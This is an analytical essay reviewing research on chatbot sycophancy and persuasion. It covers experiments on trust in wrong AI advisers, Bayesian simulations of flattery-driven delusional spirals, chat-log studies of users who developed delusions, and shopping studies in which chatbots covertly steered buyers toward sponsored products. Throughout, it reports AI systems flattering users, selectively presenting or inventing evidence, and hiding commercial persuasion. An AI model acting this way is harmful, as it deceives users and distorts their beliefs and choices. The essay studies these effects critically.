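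To settle the comparison, researchers would need to hear from the absent person. They could recruit pairs who had recently quarrelled and ask each person to write down privately what they had felt and wanted. One person from each pair would then talk about the quarrel with a chatbot, talk about it with a friend, or not talk about it at all, and then guess what the other had written. The guesses would show whether the conversation had made that person's understanding of the other more or less accurate, which Cheng and colleagues' measures can't show.

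Developers could meanwhile try making chatbots ask how the other person might see things. In the live-chat experiment, the flattering chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. The disapproving one raised it much more often, which may partly explain why people who talked to it were more willing to make amends. Eyal and colleagues' results suggest that such a question would not help the user read her brother more accurately. But the researchers also note that imagining another person's perspective tends to increase empathy and cooperation, so the question might still make her kinder to him and more willing to ring him and find out what he meant.

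## User vigilance and its need for feedback

If the user calls her brother and he says he was only tired, she learns what he meant and that the chatbot misread him. She can then be more careful with its next explanation. Those who argue for relying on users assume that people become more careful whenever they notice a mistake. Psychologists have good reasons to think that people are careful about whom they believe, but experiments published in November suggest that with chatbots, people may become more careful only when somebody shows them which answers were wrong.

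### Checks on the source and checks on the content

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for dealing with the risk that others will misinform them. Listeners need these mechanisms because they want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in them, and a falsehood may do that as well as the truth.

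Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to collide with us, but we also watch where they are going, mostly without being aware of it, and pay closer attention if somebody seems distracted or aggressive.

Some of the checks concern the source. A good informant has to be competent enough to know the truth and benevolent enough to share it. Both qualities depend on the topic and the circumstances. For example, a friend who knows a lot about Japanese prints may be a poor adviser on one she is trying to sell. Judging every case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of how trustworthy someone is.

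Listeners also check the content of what they are told against what they already believe. This takes little effort, because understanding a sentence already brings the relevant beliefs to mind. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22, which is too young to have finished medical training. If you don't trust Lucy, you ignore her. If you trust her and were only guessing about Gil, you stop thinking he is a doctor. But if you were sure that Gil is a doctor and that Lucy is reliable, you have to revise at least one of those beliefs, and you may decide that Lucy is less reliable than you thought. The argument for relying on users depends on this last step, in which people trust a source less because what it said conflicts with their beliefs.

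### Mercier's case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has argued that these checks work well. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews evidence from psychology and social science and rejects the view that people are strongly gullible, meaning that they accept harmful messages because they defer too much to others. *Not Born Yesterday* (Mercier, 2020) adds that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers.

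Part of his case is evolutionary. If listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier noted that chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to show them where something is. Humans can safely accept far more information because they are better at evaluating it. He calls this ability "open vigilance". On his account, people first check whether a claim is plausible given what they already believe. They tend to set aside a claim that fails this check unless it comes with a good argument or from someone they trust.

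Mercier thinks people today reject true information more often than they accept false information. When people have estimated the length of the Nile and then see another person's estimate, they move only about a third of the way towards it. He also agreed with his interviewer that tired or distracted people tend to stop changing their minds, whereas they would start believing anything if humans were gullible.

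He said he knew little about language models, but he was not worried that they would make public debate worse. He argued that people already have more articles than they can read, so producing more would change little, and that a source that lied to make its stories compelling would lose its audience because people "will get feedback".

This is a strong reply to fears about propaganda, but a weaker one to the worry that a chatbot will misread the user's brother. Advertisements usually fail because people suspect the advertiser's motives and there is no time for argument. The user has chosen to consult the chatbot, sees nobody trying to sell them anything, and can ask for its reasons. Mercier himself holds that trust and argument change people's minds. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that conversations with GPT-4o could increase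 belief in conspiracy theories, and that a corrective conversation reversed the change. Mercier could fairly say that this shows people responding to arguments, but the participants received the correction as part of the experiment.

### Maynard's hypothesis about fluent machines

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that chatbots may get past people's vigilance without deceiving anyone. People find it hard to talk fluently about a complicated subject they don't understand, so a person's fluency is a sign of knowledge. Patient attention takes time a person could spend on something else, so it is a sign of goodwill. A language model writes fluently whether or not it is right, and it gives up nothing by being patient. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals" because the model really has them, but they don't indicate knowledge or goodwill as they would in a person.

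On this view, people look for reasons to doubt a source and provisionally accept what they hear if they find none. A chatbot gives them few of the usual reasons, such as hesitation or an obvious motive. Maynard suggests two further ways vigilance could fail. People may rely on the chatbot to evaluate its own claims, as when the user asks it whether its reading of her brother is fair. Training on human approval can also produce flattery without the calculation that people have learned to notice in a flatterer.

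Maynard says that nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, and the research he reviews addresses related questions. He begins with a study of political persuasion involving nearly 77,000 people. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reported that arguments packed with information were the most effective in the study, but that the most persuasive ones tended to be the least accurate. This is a reason to doubt that abundant detail indicates competence, but it doesn't show that anyone had stopped being vigilant.

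Another, simpler explanation for people's trust in chatbots is that chatbots answer most factual questions correctly and users have learned this from experience. If so, trust should fall when a chatbot keeps getting things wrong. Maynard himself expects that repeated and obvious errors would make people more sceptical, but notes that many errors go undetected.

### Advisers that were always, sometimes or never right

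Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens to trust when an adviser keeps making mistakes. Participants in their four experiments first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Every question had two options, one of them correct. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting.)

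Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always defended the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

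The last three columns of the table show how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, the researchers picked a fifth question that the participant was unsure about. In the third, they picked the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

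| Experiment | People advised | Fifth question | Saw correct answers | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | Sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

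Some people would have changed their answers anyway. For a participant with confidence c, on a scale from 0 to 1, Jones and colleagues estimated that probability as:

chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

The 61% switching rate in the first experiment is less surprising than it looks, because someone who was 20% confident would switch 40% of the time by chance. The 48% rate in the third experiment is more surprising, because someone who was 95% confident would switch only 2.5% of the time by chance.

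The third experiment gives the best evidence on feedback because the researchers assigned it at random. With feedback, a previously helpful adviser persuaded 67% of people, while an unhelpful one persuaded 21% after giving four wrong answers in a row. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there was no sign that the wrong answers had made the unhelpful adviser less persuasive.

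Feedback did not protect everyone who got it. The 67% had correctly learned that their adviser had been right four times out of four, and they followed its advice when it made its first mistake. Calibrating trust to an adviser's record protects people from a bad adviser, but it doesn't help them identify which of a good adviser's replies is wrong.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the fourth experiment, the AI adviser won 83% of its disagreements in the first conversation. But in the third experiment, the helpful adviser was much more persuasive with feedback than without it, so confirmed successes can apparently build trust too.

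### Resisting a claim without doubting the adviser

Even without feedback, something in the AI adviser's false arguments made participants more likely to keep their own answers. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser won 81% of its disagreements with the no-feedback group when it defended a true answer and 48% when it defended a false one. The second experiment produced a similar gap.

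Participants resisted several of the unhelpful adviser's false claims, yet in the fifth conversation they followed it about as often as others followed an adviser that had been right every time. This contradicts the third premise of the argument for relying on users, that a user who notices a mistake will trust the system less. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

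The design also took away a clue that people often have. Participants had been wrong about two of the first four questions, and the adviser disagreed with them about two. A helpful adviser agreed with them when they were right and disagreed when they were wrong, while an unhelpful one did the reverse. Since they had been confident of all four answers, either adviser would have seemed to them to be right twice and wrong twice. If q is the probability that the user is right, r is the probability that the adviser is right, and their errors are unrelated, then on questions with two options:

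probability of agreement = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

A user who is right half the time (q = 0.5) agrees with any adviser half the time, so agreement doesn't help them judge how good the adviser is. A user who is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9) agrees with a perfect adviser 90% of the time and with one that is always wrong 10% of the time, so people who are usually right can judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them.

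This may be why some earlier studies had more encouraging results. In one cited by Jones and colleagues, people guessed the dates of historical events and learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Anyone with a rough idea of the answer can see that an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is wrong. Learning without feedback is therefore sometimes possible, but the November result shows that resisting an adviser's false claims doesn't by itself make people rely on it less. The agreement test also fails with a sycophantic chatbot, which would seem reliable because it agrees with nearly everything.

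Some participants doubted the unhelpful adviser but did not act on their doubts, so the fourth premise failed in their case. In the second experiment, participants without feedback said the unhelpful adviser had been wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. In the first experiment, participants got feedback and rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice. There were only two options, so anyone who had spotted the pattern could have picked the one it didn't recommend.

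Feedback also revealed little about the adviser's motives. In the first experiment, someone had instructed the unhelpful adviser to mislead participants, but they thought honest errors were about as likely an explanation as deliberate instruction. A user who learns that a shopping assistant gave her bad advice may likewise blame incompetence and not realize that its operator wanted her to buy the expensive ticket.

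### Human advisers, flattery and effortful thinking

In the fourth experiment, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer in 83% of conversations and with the human adviser's in 65%. They didn't know in advance whether their adviser was an AI or a human, although 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. The human advisers were ordinary recruits, arguing about questions that many of them had got wrong. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and they used mathematics in 13% of conversations, compared with 59% for GPT-5. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. The experiment therefore compares a capable model with amateurs, and it provides little evidence about a friend who knows the brother well.

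In the fifth conversation, the human advisers won 65% of their disagreements when they argued for the truth, but only 33% when they argued for something false. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%. Maynard's hypothesis roughly predicts this smaller gap for GPT-5, if listeners can tell when a person is struggling to defend a falsehood but not when a fluent model is. But the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

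Another result is harder to reconcile with Maynard. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming an answer. Without feedback, they accepted false answers about as often as true ones in the early rounds (32% and 25%). Participants who conversed with the adviser were better at telling true from false, because its explanations gave them something to check. But they also accepted false answers more often (48% compared with 32%).

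Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. When the adviser's opening message flattered the participant, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high (for example, a 71% chance instead of 50%). The researchers controlled for what the participant had written first, but they didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Formal models address whether flattery would still work on a perfectly rational user who expected it.

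People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", were somewhat harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation of the trait. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, although few claimed advanced knowledge. Maynard has speculated that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable, partly because they use AI more and trust themselves to catch its errors. The result for effortful thinking points the other way, but it comes from five short conversations and can't show the effects of relying on a chatbot for a year.

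### From physics questions to other people's minds

These experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Applying the results to a chatbot that interprets a brother's text message is therefore an inference, and that inference is stronger for some mental states than for others.

The main argument for it is that people seldom find out what someone else meant. Jones and colleagues themselves list interpersonal matters among the questions that may never be decisively settled. The employee who asked about her cold supervisor will probably never learn the correct answer, so she is in the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

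Even if she reasoned perfectly, she would learn slowly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a good chatbot reads people correctly 80% of the time and a poor one 40%, and she starts with odds of 9 to 1 that hers is good. Those odds double (0.8/0.4) each time she learns that it was right and fall to a third (0.2/0.6) each time she learns that it was wrong. If the chatbot is in fact poor, five outcomes will typically include three errors and two successes, which leaves the odds at 4 to 3 that it is good. Ten outcomes will typically bring them down to about 1 to 5. But if she finds out what somebody meant in only one conversation in ten, she would need about a hundred conversations to see ten outcomes.

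People also tend to ask about messages that puzzle them, and they are worst at judging an answer by its content when they are unsure. Combining their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true answers were about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones among people 50% confident in their own view, and about 17 points more persuasive among those 90% confident.

The inference is weakest for the user's own feelings. If the traveller knows she is tired, q is high, and a chatbot that keeps calling her angry will soon look unreliable. She doesn't need anyone to tell her the answer, at least when the feeling is clear.

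Personal matters also differ from the experiments in what is at stake and how the adviser behaves. The researchers did not pay participants for correct answers, and few participants probably cared much about sourdough. The user may defend her view of her brother harder, which would protect her if the view is right but entrench it if it is wrong. The researchers also told the adviser to argue against participants, whereas chatbots giving personal advice often tend to agree with users. When a chatbot confirms what she already suspects, its advice doesn't conflict with her beliefs, so checking the content against them won't reveal an error.

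A chatbot that describes both the user and other people may cause a further problem. If it often describes the user's own feelings correctly, she can confirm this, and her trust in it will grow. She may then also trust its account of her brother, which she can't confirm. No experiment described here tested whether trust carries over in this way. But the people who gave up a correct answer because their adviser had been right four times before made a mistake despite having good evidence of its record.

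## Whether knowing about flattery protects a perfectly rational user

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. An obvious remedy is to warn people that chatbots flatter. Whether a warning works depends partly on how well people reason, so some researchers have studied an imaginary user who reasons perfectly. If a warning wouldn't protect even this user, more careful thinking probably won't be enough to protect real users.

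### Ten agreeing answers

Perfect reasoning here means Bayesian updating, the same rule that gave probabilities for the traveller's anger and tiredness. In terms of odds, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × P(reply | claim true) / P(reply | claim false)

If a chatbot would have agreed with a user either way, the fraction is 1 and she has learned nothing.

In a hypothetical example, a user thinks there is a 60% chance that her brother resents her, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She describes ten incidents to a chatbot, and it agrees each time that he resents her. An honest chatbot would judge each incident correctly 80% of the time, with each error independent of the others, while a flatterer would always agree with her. She is equally likely to be talking to either one.

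If she never considers the possibility of flattery, each agreement multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After ten agreements she is almost certain, with odds of about 1.6 million to 1.

Suppose instead that she discounts each answer for possible flattery. The chance that the chatbot agrees with her is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if he resents her and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if he doesn't, so each agreement multiplies her odds by only 1.5. Ten agreements still make her 99% sure that he resents her. Her mistake is to treat the answers as if they came from ten different chatbots, each with its own even chance of being honest.

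Since they all came from one chatbot, she should ask how likely the whole run was:

P(ten agreements | he resents her) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.554

P(ten agreements | he doesn't) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.500

Her odds rise by a factor of only 1.11, which raises her confidence from 60% to 62%. She is now 94% sure that the chatbot is a flatterer. Her confidence about her brother peaks at 70% after two agreements and then declines, because further agreement is mostly evidence about the chatbot. Knowing about flattery seems to protect her completely, provided she does the right calculation.

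### A chatbot that flatters some of the time

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a harder case. Their example is a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe. She starts at 50%, and each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion drawn at random from her own belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
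2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot chooses a reply. With probability π it flatters her, reporting whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
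4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The user and the chatbot both know how the evidence relates to the truth, but the user doesn't know the truth, and the chatbot doesn't have to know it either. The chatbot supports whatever the user said last, so it isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular.

A naive user assumes that π is zero. An informed user knows exactly how a flatterer chooses its replies, but not how often this chatbot flatters. She begins by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then works out the truth (H) and the rate together:

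P(H, π | replies) ∝ P(replies | H, π) × P(H) × P(π)

The calculation is the same as in the invented example, where the woman stayed at 62%, but it covers a continuous range of chatbots instead of two types. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood at any point within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each of 11 flattery rates.

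Naive users almost never spiralled with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that always flattered, because their first opinion was equally likely to be right or wrong and the chatbot confirmed it either way. Even a 10% flattery rate raised the risk significantly. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also misled naive users, but at every rate above zero it did so less often than one that flattered at the same rate, so part of the harm came from repeating users' opinions back to them.

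We can also calculate directly from the rules how often naive users would ever reach 99% confidence in the falsehood if conversations had no length limit. Each reply multiplies or divides their odds by 1.5, so they reach that confidence once misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by 12. The table shows the results; stopping at 100 rounds lowers most of the figures somewhat.

| Flattery rate | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot must tell the truth |
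|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

The right-hand column describes a flatterer that can choose which evidence to report but can't falsify it. When the user states the falsehood, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas an impartial chatbot would report a supporting piece 40% of the time. If the chatbot always flatters, a naive user whose confidence in the truth is below about 29% is more likely to be pushed further from it than back toward it. In the simulations, too, truthfulness helps naive users but doesn't fully protect them.

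Informed users did much better than naive ones at every flattery rate, but Chandra and colleagues still found significantly more spirals than with an impartial chatbot when the rate was between 10% and 50%. From 60% upwards, the risk declined because such heavy flattery was easy to detect. These users avoided delusion but learned little about vaccines. Their confidence stayed near 50% because they had correctly concluded that the chatbot's answers were uninformative.

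### Why the informed user is not completely safe

The flatterer in the invented example always agreed, which soon exposed it. A chatbot that flatters 30% of the time is harder to identify. It contradicts the user often enough to seem honest, and most of its replies carry information, so she is right to keep listening. If she then gets an unlucky run of misleading evidence, some of it real and some invented, her best explanation may be that the chatbot is fairly honest and that the false claim is true.

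Among informed users, a flattering chatbot limited to true statements caused more spirals than one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect, and the rates at which the chatbots confirm false opinions support this. A flatterer that can lie confirms a false opinion every time, while a truthful one does so only 64% of the time, which is closer to an impartial chatbot's 40%.

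The remaining risk is small, however, because when a Bayesian with a correct picture of the chatbot becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. Suppose a claim is false for 100 such users and true for another 100. At most 101 of them can ever become 99% sure that it is false, so at most about one of the 100 for whom it is true can be deluded. This limit applies to the average over all the flattery rates she thought possible, and the risk at a particular rate can be higher. But it shows that the large numbers in the table come from the naive user's false assumption about the chatbot, and that in this setting a warning removes most of the danger.

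Chandra and colleagues compare the result to "Bayesian persuasion", in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the strategy. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's evidence looks equally damning for those 30 and for 30 innocent people. A judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely will convict all 60. If the judge required 99% certainty, even the best strategy would secure only about 30.3 convictions on average. Knowing the strategy therefore doesn't cancel its effect, but the effect is slight at such a high threshold.

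A slight effect can still matter when there are many users. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. This is a good reason for developers to reduce flattery, but a weak reason to tell an individual user that knowing about flattery won't help her.

### No outside evidence

The simulated user learns about the world only through the chatbot. Most people can also ask a doctor, read a newspaper or ring their brother, so on this point the simulation is too pessimistic. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents another mathematical model of the problem, in which the user's belief can settle in either of two states. Genuine outside information can reverse a false belief in this model if the information is strong enough, but weak evidence may not.

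A few reliable sources can change a Bayesian's mind even when she is almost certain. Suppose a user is 99% sure of a falsehood, and two independent sources, each right 90% of the time, contradict her. Her confidence falls to about 55%, and a third such source would lower it to 12%.

But she has to hear from those sources and believe them. The employee with the cold supervisor can ask only the supervisor. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice. The simulation's assumption is nearly true for someone that isolated.

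### A chatbot whose strategy never changes

The simulated chatbot flatters at a constant rate and has no memory. If the user changes her mind, its next flattering reply supports her new opinion, which can help her give up the delusion.

Real chatbots seem less flexible. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. It estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones, and how quickly the effect faded. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users started weaker but lasted longer, and was larger after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest overall. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would later endorse a delusion.

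If this is right, the simulation is too optimistic, and a chatbot may keep defending a delusion after the user begins to doubt it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Mehta and colleagues could only test whether earlier messages predicted later ones. Something else, such as a change of topic, might have produced both. They also studied people who had already come to harm, among whom chatbots that persist in this way may be unusually common.

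A chatbot that changes its strategy would also undermine the informed user's main defence, which is to learn how much it flatters and discount its replies accordingly. Torres, for example, began with office tasks. A chatbot that is reliable about spreadsheets could earn a reputation for honesty and then flatter him about his theories.

The simulated chatbot also has only two pieces of evidence to choose from. With ten, a truthful flatterer could find support for a falsehood 99% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰), making it almost as dangerous to a naive user as a liar. But an informed user would find the flatterer easier to spot.

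The assumed amount of flattery, π, may however be too high. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimated it at 50% to 70% for leading chatbots, based on tests that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. Fanous and colleagues counted 58% of cases as sycophantic, but models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 15%. Neither figure directly measures how often a chatbot selects evidence to please someone, and newer models may flatter less.

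### Ideal reasoning

The simulation is too optimistic about real users. Its informed user knows the flatterer's exact method and keeps track of hundreds of possibilities at once. Few people could do that, and many would probably discount each answer separately, like the woman who reached 99%. People also enjoy agreement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, participants rated flattering replies more highly. In Jones and colleagues' feedback experiments, many people followed an adviser they considered unreliable. Chandra and colleagues report that both Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on spiralling.

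Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how real people respond to true but selectively chosen examples. They told 557 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another example from GPT-5.1. For one group, the researchers told GPT-5.1 to choose examples that obeyed the rule but also fitted the participant's guess. Someone who guessed "increasing by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which obeys the rule but doesn't show that the guess is wrong.

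Only 8.4% of this group found the rule, and their confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100. Among people whose examples were random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. When GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which examples to choose, people did about as badly as when it was told to confirm guesses, with 5.9% finding the rule and confidence rising by 5.4 points.

These participants resemble the naive user facing a truthful flatterer, because nobody told them how the chatbot chose its examples. The experiment therefore can't show whether a warning would have helped. The puzzle was also abstract, with little at stake. In the group that saw random examples, 16% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming examples, but the difference in confidence between the two groups is too large for the missing ratings to explain easily.

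Chandra and colleagues call their ideal user an upper bound on how well people can resist flattery, but this holds only for people who read the same replies and try to learn from them. Someone who ignores the chatbot, stops after five messages or stubbornly keeps her old opinion can't spiral, even if she reasons badly. The stubbornness people showed about the length of the Nile makes them less accurate when the adviser is right, but it would protect them from spiraling.

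### What happened in real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* by Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studies the same chat logs as Mehta and colleagues. The logs contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations between 19 users and chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour and had a Gemini model label every message for them. In a sample of 560 labels, 78% matched the majority view of human raters.

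The chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as hugely significant in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". They summarised what the user had just said in 36.3% of messages, and often did both, restating an idea and then exaggerating its importance. This fits the feedback that Chandra and colleagues simulated, in which the user offers an opinion and the chatbot returns a stronger version of it.

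The simulation leaves out much of what appears in the logs. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and all expressed affection for it. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. A user in love with a chatbot is doing more than weighing its evidence, and she may have reasons to keep talking to it that a warning about flattery doesn't address.

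Moore and colleagues found their participants through a survey for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. They then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how common delusional thinking is among users in general. The sample also leaves out people who were harmed but were too ashamed or too unwell to come forward, and the many who heard the same praise and dismissed it.

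The 37.5% figure also can't show that grand praise causes delusions, because there was no comparison group. If chatbots praise contented users just as often, the figure does little to predict who will develop delusions. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers need to start from ordinary conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude. They found severe distortion of beliefs in 0.076% of those conversations, though this figure covers only one company's chatbot and relies on an AI classifier to identify cases.

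## Recognising influence and resisting it

Recognising influence means noticing an attempt to influence, and resisting it means not being moved by the attempt. A person can do either without the other. Torres and Brooks, for example, recognised influence without resisting it when they suspected their chatbots of flattery but carried on spiralling. This is a problem for the argument for relying on users, which depends on people resisting influence by recognising it.

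When the travel company's chatbot offers the tired traveller its most expensive ticket, there are four possible outcomes:

| | She doesn't buy the ticket | She buys it |
|---|---|---|
| **She notices the push** | She sees that the chatbot has hardly mentioned cheaper flights, and looks elsewhere. | She sees the same thing, but it is late and the button is in front of her. |
| **She doesn't notice** | Her employer won't pay for a fare that high. | She thinks the chatbot has found her the best flight. |

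It is easy to forget the case in which she neither notices nor buys. People turn down recommendations for many reasons that have nothing to do with vigilance, so a low rate of noticing doesn't mean that everyone is being steered. Buying the ticket doesn't prove influence either, because she might have chosen it anyway. Nobody can settle this for a single traveller, so researchers compare groups:

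effect of steering = P(chooses promoted option | steered) − P(chooses it | not steered)

### Shoppers who noticed

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) gave 528 people in the United Kingdom ten minutes to ask a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels. They instructed the assistant to favour *Norwegian Wood* with some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* with the others, without lying. They told all participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. In one conversation, the assistant was promoting *Norwegian Wood* to a participant who liked fantasy. It conceded that *Kafka*, a novel with talking cats, suited this taste, then suggested that a reader with such an "adventurous spirit" might enjoy something different.

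The steering had a large effect on which book participants then said they would buy. Reversing its direction would have changed the choices of about 36% of them. That figure compares two opposite pushes, so either push alone would have changed fewer choices. When the researchers asked whether the assistant had tried to influence them, 61% of participants said yes. Of these, 96% also named the right book, so few can have been guessing. The steering still significantly shifted the choices of people who noticed it. The effect was larger among those who hadn't noticed, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

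Some of the 61% may have noticed the influence only after they had chosen a novel. Werner and colleagues asked about it at that point and offered a bonus for correct answers, which may have led people to work out what the assistant had been doing. Those who noticed earlier had little reason to resist, because the novels had similar prices and ratings, and a shopper could see that the assistant was favouring one and still think it sounded good.

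Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a larger test with 2,012 American e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, usually without telling them. Some participants used a search engine and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Participants could name the books they thought were being promoted, and the detection score in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

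| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Even if all of those people chose sponsored books, another 39% of the group must have chosen one without noticing the bias. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to notice but also less effective. With the covert chatbot, 14.6% reported bias and 59% chose an unsponsored book, so at least 45% neither noticed the bias nor chose a sponsored book.

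The chatbots praised sponsored books and added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Playing down the other books was more strongly associated with success than praise was, although the researchers did not assign these tactics at random. A shopper can discount gushing praise fairly easily but is less likely to realise that a book she passed over deserved a better description.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite both shopping studies as evidence that detecting manipulation and resisting it may be separate problems. The study by Werner and colleagues supports this directly, since it compares people who noticed with people who didn't. The labels tested by Salvi and colleagues are weaker evidence. They raised the detection score by about 17 points but cut sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This looks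 like a failure of resistance until one works out how large a fall to expect. Suppose that an extra 17% of participants noticed the promotion, and that noticing protected them completely, so that they chose sponsored books no more often than people whose chatbot merely showed those books first. The overall fall would then be:

0.172 × (61.2 − 26.8) ≈ 5.9 points

The result was almost exactly this, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so noticing the persuasion may have had no effect. The labels may have failed mainly because most people still didn't recognise the persuasion.

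Salvi and colleagues also tested whether disclosure changed people's choices. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the choice again. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. If this change came entirely from people with sponsored books, roughly a quarter of those who had kept one after open persuasion gave it up. The rest kept a book they knew a chatbot had promoted to them. Keeping it may have been sensible, because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average.

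### Advice that was harmful by design

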